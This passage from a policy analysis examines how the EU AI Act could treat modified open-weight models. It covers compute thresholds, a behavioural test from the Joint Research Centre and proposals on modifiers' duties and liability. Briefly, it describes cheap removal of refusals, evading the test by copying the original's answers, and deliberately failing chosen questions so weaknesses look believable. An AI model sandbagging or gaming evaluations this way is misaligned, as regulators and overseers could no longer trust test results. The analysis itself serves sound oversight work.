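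Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. They treat the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present the same figure as how long the models can resist. Either way, computing time is a small obstacle. Much protein data is public, so the cost of data may protect specialised biological models less well than it protects language models.

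These amounts of compute are tiny by the standards of a compute trigger. The *Deep Ignorance* models had trained on 550 billion tokens, so 305 million more adds about 0.06%. The EU's one-third threshold is about 600 times higher. For the largest protein model, undoing the filter took up to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.4% of the original training compute by the usual formula. Neither model is general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, since the first was trained with too little compute and the second handles only proteins. But if the same proportions held for a larger language model, someone could restore what its developer had deliberately left out and remain far below the threshold.

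## A test of behavioural change from the EU's Joint Research Centre

In a 2025 study, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked when a modified model behaves differently enough from the original to count as a new model under the AI Act. They propose two ways of comparing a model's answers before and after modification, and a cheaper substitute for both. Someone who restores filtered knowledge with $80 of computing time will never reach a compute threshold, but such a comparison might reveal the change.

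They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The JRC released it on 14 October 2025 with five other studies of general-purpose models. The JRC says the experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, but the Commission chose compute as the main sign of a significant change. The study's motivating example is a provider that develops a new version of its own model. The guidelines treat that version as the same model, so at present the test could matter only for changes made by anyone other than the original provider.

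### How the test scores a model's abilities

The version that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer starts with a capability profile, a short list of scores for broad abilities. The same four researchers explain the scores in a companion study. There, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, took a list of 14 abilities inspired by research on human intelligence and kept four:

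- attention and search, such as finding the relevant facts in a long text
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They left out planning and social understanding, among others, and admit that a different selection could be defensible.

To measure the four abilities, they recommend ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) collected the questions from 20 existing benchmarks for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, most of them for abilities or kinds of knowledge. A puzzle about what someone wrongly believes might rate 4 for social understanding and 0 for arithmetic. Each level is meant to be answerable by about a tenth as many people as the level below, so roughly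 one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Nobody has checked the top of the scale on people, because that would take about 100,000 participants.

To score a model's reasoning, testers group the questions by how much reasoning they need and leave out those that demand more of another ability than of reasoning. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that answers 70% of level 3 questions and 40% of level 4 questions would score about 3.7. Unlike an ordinary percentage, this score hardly changes if someone adds 500 hard questions, because the success rate at each level stays the same.

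In the published scores, one derivative, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, averages 3.68 over the four domains, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, averages 3.73. A rule based on size or compute would put these two models far apart. The comparison makes the small model look more capable than it is, though, because the domains don't include factual knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues found that large models have much more of it.

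### The distance between two profiles

Once testers have a profile for the original model and one for the modified model, they need a single number for the difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose the sum of the differences, which mathematicians call the L1 or Manhattan distance:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

where a and b are the scores of the modified and original models. The alternative they discuss at most length is the largest single difference. Suppose the original model scores 3 in every domain.

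| Modified model | Sum of differences | Largest difference | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 5) | 2 | 2 | It became much better at reasoning |
| (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) | 2 | 0.5 | It improved slightly at everything |
| (1, 3, 3, 3) | 2 | 2 | It became much worse at finding information |

The researchers prefer the sum because it covers every domain and adds up over successive modifications. If one company raises the first score by 1 and another then raises the second score by 1, each step has a distance of 1 and the final model is at distance 2 from the original. The largest single difference would be 1 for each step and 1 for both together, so it wouldn't reflect the accumulated change. The distances add up exactly only if later changes don't reverse earlier ones. If the second company undoes the first company's work, each step has a distance of 1 but the final model is at distance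 0 from the original.

All three models in the table are at distance 2, but a regulator concerned about dangerous abilities would worry only about the first. A distance shows that a model has changed, and therefore that its old documentation may no longer describe it, but not whether the model has become dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately leave aside the question of when a change creates a systemic risk. Answering it requires a separate test with a fixed level. For example, a rule that applied once reasoning reached 4.5 would cover only (3, 3, 3, 5) of the three. It would also cover a model that went from (3, 3, 3, 4.4) to (3, 3, 3, 4.6), even though its distance is only 0.2.

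Counting both gains and losses makes sense if the purpose is to keep documentation accurate, because companies that build products on a model need to know about both. Counting only the gains would give 2, 2 and 0 for the three models in the table, and would spare people who only shrink a model to fit on a laptop.

The published averages give some idea of how large a distance of 2 is. GPT-4o averages 3.90 across the four domains and OpenAI's o1-mini averages 4.44, so the distance between them must be at least 4 × 0.54, or about 2.2. The distance between Llama models with 90 and 405 billion parameters may be as small as 0.4. OpenAI and Meta treat all four as different models, so product names would be little help in choosing a threshold.

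Pacchiardi and colleagues do not set a threshold, partly because they lacked data on how many altered models would count as new at each possible threshold. The companion study shows that a small difference in score can change how a model is classified. Burden and colleagues suggest that a score of 4.0 captures the models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o's average in their own table is just below 4.0.

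### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can have identical profiles and still answer many questions differently. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed to study how similar different language models are. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The formula is

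κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For questions with n options and models with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. If both models get 80% of four-option questions right, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they give the same answer to 90% of the questions, then

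κ = (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71.

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models.

| Change | Accuracy before and after | Same answer | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the answers change, but the overall score doesn't | 80%, 80% | 90% | 0.71 |
| One answer in 20 goes from wrong to right, and nothing else changes | 80%, 85% | 95% | 0.84 |
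| The models make their mistakes on entirely different questions | 80%, 80% | 60% | −0.15 |

The modified model in the second row has become more capable, yet by this measure it is closer to the original than the model in the first row, which has gained nothing overall. If all the newly correct answers were to hard reasoning questions, its capability profile might change considerably. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe the two measures as mostly independent. They recommend using profiles to decide whether a general-purpose model is new, because item-by-item comparisons depend heavily on the choice of questions, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of benchmarks. This dependence on the choice of questions is useful to a regulator looking for changes in one field.

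In the full version of CAPA, testers use the probability that each model gives to every option instead of just its final choice. As a result, a model compared with itself can score 0, the same as two unrelated models. This happens, for example, if the model gives the right option a probability of 80% on every four-option question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. In that case c_obs is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)², or 0.653, which equals c_exp, so CAPA is 0. A regulator would need to know how the original model scores against itself before setting a threshold. The simpler version, which uses only the chosen answers, gives an unchanged model a score of 1, but Goel and colleagues found it less informative.

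The evidence for CAPA also comes from a different use. Goel and colleagues showed that language models grading other models' answers favour models similar to themselves, and that a strong model learns more from a weaker one if the two are less alike. These findings suggest the measure reflects something real about behaviour, but they don't show how low a score should be before a derivative counts as new. The measure also works best with multiple-choice questions, which would miss much of what changed in an agent such as Cursor's Composer 2.

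### Cheaper signs of a large change

Testing every derivative takes work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, quantities that might predict a change in behaviour without a full test. They list the cost of the modification, the compute used, the amount and variety of training data, and the strength of the change, such as how many digits quantisation removed. Each can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model. The Commission's one-third criterion is a relative proxy.

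For quantisation, which needs no training data and almost no compute, the only useful proxy is the strength of the change. The researchers' list of methods omits merging, although they say the list is incomplete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models, counts merging as a way of deriving a model, alongside further training and quantisation. An obvious proxy for merges would be each parent model's share of the weights, but TNG found that one behaviour of its merged models changed abruptly at a share of about 50%. A small difference in this proxy can therefore sometimes mean a large difference in behaviour.

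Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to find out which proxies work. Researchers would take one method, such as fine-tuning with LoRA, and choose the quantities that describe it. They would vary these systematically on several base models and measure the distance between the profiles before and after. If a proxy predicted the distance well, a regulator could convert a threshold for behavioural change into a threshold for the proxy. Suppose LoRA training on 10 million tokens typically produced a distance of 0.8, and training on 100 million tokens produced 1.3. A regulator that set the limit at a distance of 1 could then set the data threshold at roughly 25 million tokens.

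The researchers did not run these experiments. Their sample plan, which involves quantising models such as GPT-2 to 8, 6 and 4 bits, would provide little evidence about current models. But they think a few popular methods account for most derivatives, so a regulator would not have to study every method. The regulator would have to treat methods that add skills separately from methods that remove them.

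### Experiments since 2025

No published trial seems to have followed this protocol from start to finish. The closest is Usama and Qadir's study of model updates, *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026). They imagined a company that declares before training which kinds of question an update should affect. They then measured how many answers to other kinds of question changed. They trained updates for models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields.

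When Usama and Qadir used LoRA to teach a model a new field or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were inside the area the update was declared to cover. One medical update to a Qwen model changed 9.9% of its answers to questions outside medicine, but raised its accuracy on those questions by only 1.1 points. Comparing overall scores would have missed nearly all of these changes, which is a good reason to compare individual answers too.

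Usama and Qadir also found that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two models' probabilities differ, was a good proxy for the number of changed answers outside the declared area. Across 256 modified models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.94. Testers have to run both models to calculate the KL divergence, so this result doesn't support proxies that come from training records, such as compute or cost. It does suggest that the KL divergence could be an easy first test, because testers don't need to know the right answers to the questions.

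There is evidence that training records alone would often be a poor guide. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models on different amounts of data to recognise false answers, repeating each set-up 59 times with a different random seed. In one set-up, most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several did hardly better than guessing. The compute, cost and amount of data were the same in every run. The task was narrow and some of the models were small and old, so large general-purpose models may vary less. But a company that retrains a model for each customer could not assume that one test covered every version.

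### Advantages over counting compute

The best argument for testing behaviour is that the same test works for every kind of modification. Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models can all be given the same questions, and nobody has to decide whether to add up the compute used to train a merged model's parents or include the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. The test could also detect large changes that took very little compute, like those in s1.

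The test also needs no training records, which modifiers often don't publish. Choi and colleagues randomly chose 200 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that had a model card, 65% listed the main training settings. A regulator could test the rest without requesting any information from their makers.

However, testers need to know which model to compare the modified one with, and this was not obvious for Composer 2 or R1T2 Chimera. A test with a fixed danger level avoids this problem because it needs only the modified model.

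A behavioural test would also fit quite well with the Commission's guidelines, which treat compute only as an indication of a significant change. A large distance between profiles would be direct evidence that a model's generality or capabilities had changed. The Commission could cite this evidence against a modifier that had used far less than a third of the original compute, although the modifier could object that the Commission had never announced such a test.

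### Noise and missed dangers

Scores vary even when nobody has changed the model. Usama and Qadir found that grouping the same prompts differently on the chips changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unmodified model's replies in open-ended chat. Multiple-choice answers were much more stable. Any threshold has to be above this background variation, which testers can measure by comparing the original model with itself.

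The sum of differences is particularly sensitive to noise, because random errors in different domains never cancel out. If each score varies between tests with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, two tests of the same model will differ by an average of 2σ/√π, or about 0.11, per domain. Over four domains this adds up to about 0.45, slightly more than the minimum distance between the two Llama models. Repeating the tests and averaging the scores would reduce the problem.

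The test may need more domains, but noise also makes them harder to add. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose four domains over the full ADeLe list for simplicity and expected to lose only a little sensitivity. The loss may be large for dangerous knowledge, because none of the four covers what a model knows about biology or chemistry. Someone could restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out and hardly change the profile. ADeLe has a scale for knowledge of the natural sciences, but it covers everything from astronomy to ecology, so a gain in virology alone might disappear in the average. If the test used all 18 scales with the same amount of noise, an unchanged model would appear to have moved by about 2.

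Modifying a model can change its behaviour in important ways without changing its abilities. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The fine-tuned model might do just as well as before on reasoning and comprehension tests, and so might a model altered to stop refusing harmful requests.

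Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile, which would describe what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They leave this for later work, but other researchers have started on it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) is about measuring propensities and uses ADeLe's question ratings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses identical prompts to compare fine-tuned models with their starting points on eight kinds of bad behaviour. It also tracks refusals and competence, which helps distinguish a model that has become more harmful from one that has just become worse at answering. A few targeted comparisons like these would probably be more useful to a regulator than a more detailed general profile.

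A modifier who wanted to avoid being classed as a provider might also cheat by training a model to repeat the original's answers on the public questions. Zhou and colleagues warn of a similar tactic, in which a malicious provider could use their public rating scales to decide which questions a strong model should get wrong, so that its weaknesses look believable. Testers would need a private set of questions with the same range of difficulty as the public ones, and would have to replace them from time to time.

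They will need harder questions anyway. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, already averages 5.33 on a test whose questions are rated no higher than 5, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. ADeLe's scale is open at the top to allow for this, but someone has to write and rate the new questions.

### The cost of testing derivatives

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the tests to be "moderately burdensome" unless someone finds good proxies. According to Zhou and colleagues, running a small model on all 16,108 questions takes a few hours on one chip, while a very large model may need hundreds or thousands of chip-hours. A shorter version with 6,179 questions needs about a third as much computation and gives nearly the same profiles.

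At five hours per model and $4 an hour, testing a small derivative costs $20. Testing all 170,000 Qwen derivatives would cost $3.4 million, or about $1.1 million with the shorter version of the test. Testing only the most popular 1.5%, about 2,550 models, would cost roughly $51,000. If 200 new derivatives appeared every day, about 42 chips running around the clock could keep up. These costs are modest for a regulator, though they would be higher if many of the derivatives were large.

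Staff time would be a bigger problem than computing power. Someone has to get each model running, including adapters that work only with a particular base model, and check whether a strange result comes from the model or the software. The AI Office's model evaluation unit has roughly one person for every 4,700 Qwen derivatives. Tests for dangerous abilities cost far more than a general profile, because they may need biologists or security experts to design the tasks and judge the answers. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) announces joint work with the AI Office on how to get meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden. That work concerns the providers of the most advanced models, who can afford much more testing than most modifiers.

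Testers could screen all derivatives with a quick proxy and fully test only those it flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 derivatives have changed a great deal, and that the proxy flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Testers would then fully test 18 + 98 = 116 models instead of 1,000, and would miss two of the 20 that had changed a great deal.

This works only if the proxy's mistakes are roughly random. With compute as the proxy, the missed models would mostly be those modified with little compute, such as models whose refusals had been removed. A short behavioural comparison is a better first step. Having an 8-billion-parameter model and its derivative each write 500 tokens in reply to 1,000 prompts takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in less than a minute, though it would probably take a few minutes in practice. The prompts could include harmful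 requests, which would immediately reveal a loss of refusals.

Testers should also run the full test on a random sample of the models that passed the screening. If they tested 300 and found no large changes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest had changed that much. With tens of thousands of derivatives, hundreds of large changes could still go undetected, so a regulator would want to run the full test on the most widely used models whatever the screening showed.

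## Two proposals for dividing duties between developer and modifier

Lawmakers have to decide whether the modifier or the original provider must act when a behavioural test shows that a derivative has become dangerous. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) propose starting with duties for original providers and adding duties for modifiers only if modified models keep causing harm. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose giving modifiers duties from the start, depending on how much risk their modifications add.

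### Starting with the original provider

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI weigh three policies. The first is to regulate modifiers directly. This lets a regulator act against whoever made a dangerous change, but requires it to supervise thousands of people and companies, many of whom lack the money or information to comply. The second is to regulate only original providers. There are few of them to supervise, but the regulator may have no power over a modifier who bypasses their safeguards, and a provider that may not train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do it. The third is to pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets victims sue over careless behaviour. This is the least disruptive option, but victims can sue only after the harm and may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong.

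The researchers recommend first issuing guidance that advises modifiers to choose well-documented base models, update the documentation, and hold back any modification that seems dangerous until they have reduced the risk. They also recommend that any regulation of original providers require them to identify which modifications could raise risks to an unacceptable level and guard against these where feasible. Duties for modifiers would follow only if modified models still caused enough harm.

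In March 2025 Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. The evidence is now stronger for images. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Waiting for evidence makes sense for harms that happen often enough to count, but much less sense for a biological attack, because the first one could be the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent.

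If duties for modifiers did become necessary, Williams and colleagues would apply them only to people who modify an already regulated model. These modifiers would be covered if they knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, unless the original provider had shown that the model was safe even without them. They would also be covered if they had other reasons to believe the risk might now be unacceptable. Regulators could list signs of this, such as a warning from the original provider, a large gain on tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute.

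For compute, they suggest starting at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the law, a level they call "very high". Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the starting point would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's threshold is one-third of the base model's training compute, which is about 170 times higher for a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A modifier covered by the rules would have to register with the authorities, describing the base model, the changes and the planned use. It would also have to show that the changes do not make the risk unacceptable, or that it has dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. It could rely on the original provider's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) by showing that the argument still holds after the changes.

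Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation. A company that alters a certified aircraft must test how the alteration affects the whole aircraft, but it needs a completely new certificate only for an extensive redesign. The comparison depends on the original design being certified, and few open-weight models come with a safety case.

Williams and colleagues also consider other ways of choosing which modifiers to cover. Company size is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk. The type of training data is a better indicator, but weapons-related biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology. A gain in capability is probably a good indicator of some risks, but nobody can measure it until after the modification. Regulators could express such a gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most of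 the techniques examined improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Expressing gains this way would combine a compute trigger with a capability trigger, but they consider the measure difficult to calculate and interpret.

### Duties that depend on risk

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, start from the current AI Act. Article 25 covers changes to high-risk systems, so one could argue that someone who modifies a general-purpose model has no duties. In Hacker and Holweg's example of what would follow, a company uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk and publishes the result as a chatbot. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the original provider did not make the change and may not know about it. Unless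 the company becomes a provider, nobody has to assess the new risks.

They therefore apply Article 25 to models by analogy, relying on recital 109, though they accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same result more directly from recital 97 and the Act's definition of a provider, but does not specify how big the change must be. This approach seems safer because it does not rely on a test designed for systems.

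Hacker and Holweg propose a test called "compute and consequence scanning" to decide when a change is big enough to make the modifier a provider. It is big enough if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or if a structured review of the likely consequences finds a major new risk. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In a common version, a team rates each factor from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings. If a fine-tuned model might give dangerous medical advice, the team could rate this 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives a score of 216. Clumsy wording might be rated 2, 7 and 1, for a score of 14.

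Under this test, fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would normally have no legal effect. Fine-tuning on hate speech would make the modifier a provider, and so would editing the weights to remove refusals, however little compute it took. Hacker and Holweg are stricter about distillation, which they say generally creates an entirely new model. A company that sold a model like s1 after 26 minutes of training would then have a provider's full duties, which seems excessive.

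The scan can also miss problems that may be hard to predict from the training data alone. Hacker and Holweg themselves cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unexpected ways. The scan therefore works best together with tests of the finished model.

Hacker and Holweg call their wider plan "federated compliance". The original provider tests the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier tests the derivative in the setting where people will use it. The same tests are then run on both models, and a fault that appears only in the derivative presumably came from the modification. To allow this comparison for closed models, providers could place reference copies in a voluntary repository. If a provider did not, a new law could let courts presume that the fault was already in its base model until the provider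 proved otherwise. The repository would add less for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Modifiers could list their models in a second voluntary register.

They also want to change the Act, which now gives a modifier either all of a provider's duties or none. Modifiers that made substantial changes would have to assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. For minor changes, an internal scan and some documentation would be enough.

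### Liability as a manufacturer

The AI Act does not cover compensation for victims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer.

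Hacker and Holweg want the same test to apply under both laws, so that a modifier who becomes a provider under the AI Act automatically becomes a manufacturer under the directive. The directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial modification", but the AI Act defines the term only for systems, so a court might find that no safety rule sets a threshold for models. It would then use the directive's fallback, under which a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Compute is not part of this test, so a dangerous modification that used little compute could make a company a manufacturer even if the Commission does not regard it as a provider.

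If an original provider tests how dangerous others could make its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it has arguably foreseen dangerous modifications. Under the fallback, a modifier could then argue that its modification was not substantial and that it is therefore not a manufacturer.

A modifier can also escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This rule is easy to apply to a car with new brakes, but in a language model even a separate adapter can affect every answer. Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the original and modified models is a sensible way to apply it, because it identifies the part of the *behaviour* that changed. The exemption helps less if the modifier builds the model into its own product, since a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it chose to include.

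The directive has wide gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, or loss of private data. The recitals of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), confirm that discrimination, privacy breaches and purely economic losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim. Victims of these must rely on other national laws, which often require proof of fault.

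According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification after the new directive's starting date may bring an older product under its rules. If someone fine-tunes a 2025 model in 2027, the new rules may therefore apply to the modifier but not to the original provider. Member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026, but Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that many were making no progress.

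### A small firm with a dangerous model

Suppose a firm with ten employees downloads an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 60 trillion tokens. The firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of security reports so that it can find flaws in customers' software, then publishes the weights to advertise its paid service. A month later, an outside tester finds that the fine-tuned model completes six out of ten simulated attacks on company networks, while the base model completes none.

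The original training took about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuning took 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $50 in rented computing time. The one-third threshold is 200,000 times as high as the fine-tuning figure, and the 10% threshold that Williams and colleagues suggest is about 50,000 times as high. The table adds three variations on this case and is based on the assumption that their rules would cover base models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

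| Case | Over the Commission's one-third threshold? | Duties under Williams and colleagues' rules for modifiers? | Provider under Hacker and Holweg's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's hacking model | No | Yes, if it had reason to suspect the danger | Yes |
| The same, but from a base model just below 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| A copy with refusals deliberately removed | No | Yes, unless the base is safe without them | Yes |
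| A copy that lost its refusals by accident | No | Only if the modifier had reason to suspect it | Yes, if the scan finds a major risk |

The second row shows the main weakness in Williams and colleagues' rules. They acknowledge that a modifier could make a less advanced model dangerous, but they exclude such models to avoid extending the rules to models that nobody regulates yet. Hacker and Holweg's test covers this case, though at present it could subject the firm to the full set of duties for systemic risk. A ten-person firm could hardly carry these out, which is a good argument for the lighter duties that Hacker and Holweg propose.

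The firm knew both the base model and its own training data, and anyone training a model on security flaws should expect it to get better at hacking. The original provider probably did not know that the firm existed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers cannot trace what happens to weights after release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, jointly produced the framework.

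If duties depend on knowledge, a firm that never tests its model can say it had no reason to worry. Regulators could prevent this by treating certain training data as reason enough to worry. Hacker and Holweg avoid the problem in principle by requiring everyone to do a scan, but a firm can still do a careless one.

**Who could have prevented it?** The original provider could have kept the weights private, but that would have denied them to everyone else who wanted to use them. Tse and colleagues recommend the less drastic precaution of setting lower capability triggers for the release of open-weight models, because the provider cannot add safeguards later. If a closed model needs extra protection at 80 points on some test, and fine-tuning typically adds 15, the trigger for an open-weight model might be 65. The firm could have prevented the harm with much less sacrifice by testing the derivative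 before publishing it and, after seeing the result, offering only the paid service.

Elsewhere in their paper, Hacker and Holweg argue on economic grounds that duties should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. They apply this to original developers, because one company can then act instead of a thousand. Here, the same reasoning places the duty on the firm, because its change was unusual and easy to check. Thousands of people remove refusals in much the same way, so the duty to prevent that would fall on the original provider if it had a reliable defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid such protections.

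The firm can delete the weights, close its service and warn users, but it can't recall the copies. The original provider can do even less. It could publish a safer version of the base model, but, as Tse and colleagues point out, updates work only if others adopt them. In the early stages of Williams and colleagues' plan, the regulator might have no power over the firm.

The site hosting a model's weights can stop further downloads within minutes, even if the uploader is anonymous or refuses to cooperate. Hacker and Holweg would give hosting services duties similar to those the EU's Digital Services Act places on online platforms, such as letting people report harmful models. Williams and colleagues leave hosting sites for future research, which is a significant omission in a plan for open-weight models. Many of the measures they list for original providers, such as checking customers' identities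 and cutting off access, work only when the provider controls the weights.

If criminals used the model to attack companies, those companies would probably get nothing under the Product Liability Directive, because it compensates only natural persons. Private victims might also get nothing, because it is doubtful that a model is defective just because criminals can misuse it. The directive is better suited to accidents, such as a model wrongly telling people to delete important files. If private users lost €4 million this way, and the firm was the only manufacturer at fault and had €200,000, it could pay only 5% of their losses.

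If the base model was defective too, victims could claim the whole €4 million from the original provider, which could then try to recover a share from the firm. The victims' chance of full payment depends on finding the fault in the base model. Hacker and Holweg would hold the original provider liable if its model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. But a short test can easily miss an output that appears only once in 100 attempts. The directive helps somewhat by letting courts presume a defect or its causal role if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely. If nobody can pay, member states may use compensation schemes but do not have to.

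### The burden on small modifiers

Open-source developers can object that rules for modifiers put the most work on those least able to do it. A large company has lawyers and security experts, but a three-person firm may have neither. Williams and colleagues warn that high compliance costs could drive small firms out and leave the market to a few large ones. Even a light duty, such as a half-day scan of each model, would require 100 working days of effort for the roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives that appear each day, nearly all of them harmless.

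Singling out open weights may also be unfair. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them through an API. The paper still recommends retesting models after modification and making those who deploy modified models liable for defects, so it mainly objects to restricting the weights.

The best reply is that a small firm can do as much damage as a large one with the same model, and that it knows things about its own changes that nobody else does. A modifier that has the weights can also find and fix problems more easily than one working through an API. Hacker and Holweg admit that their full programme could be prohibitive for small companies, so they would let those that mainly customise existing models use consequence scanning, codes of conduct and documentation templates. These companies would remain fully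 liable for harm. Under the directive, a larger manufacturer that builds in a small supplier's software can agree by contract not to pass the cost on to the supplier, but this does not limit what victims can claim.

Other proposals from 2026 would limit each company's duties to what it controls. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) would have a company document its own fine-tuning data but not the huge dataset used to train the base model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an official record of who holds each layer of an AI system, so that the owner of the finished product is not automatically responsible for layers it cannot control. This would be fair to small firms, but they also need information from the companies whose models they build on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies building on general-purpose models depend on the original provider's assurances about how the model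 behaves. Without these assurances, even a conscientious firm might not notice that it had damaged a safeguard.

Hobbyists have the strongest case for exemption, and the Product Liability Directive largely grants it by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a hobbyist's derivative into a paid product, the company, not the hobbyist, can be liable for a defect in the derivative. Companies therefore have a reason to choose derivatives with good records of origin and testing, which gives hobbyists who want others to use their models a reason to keep such records.
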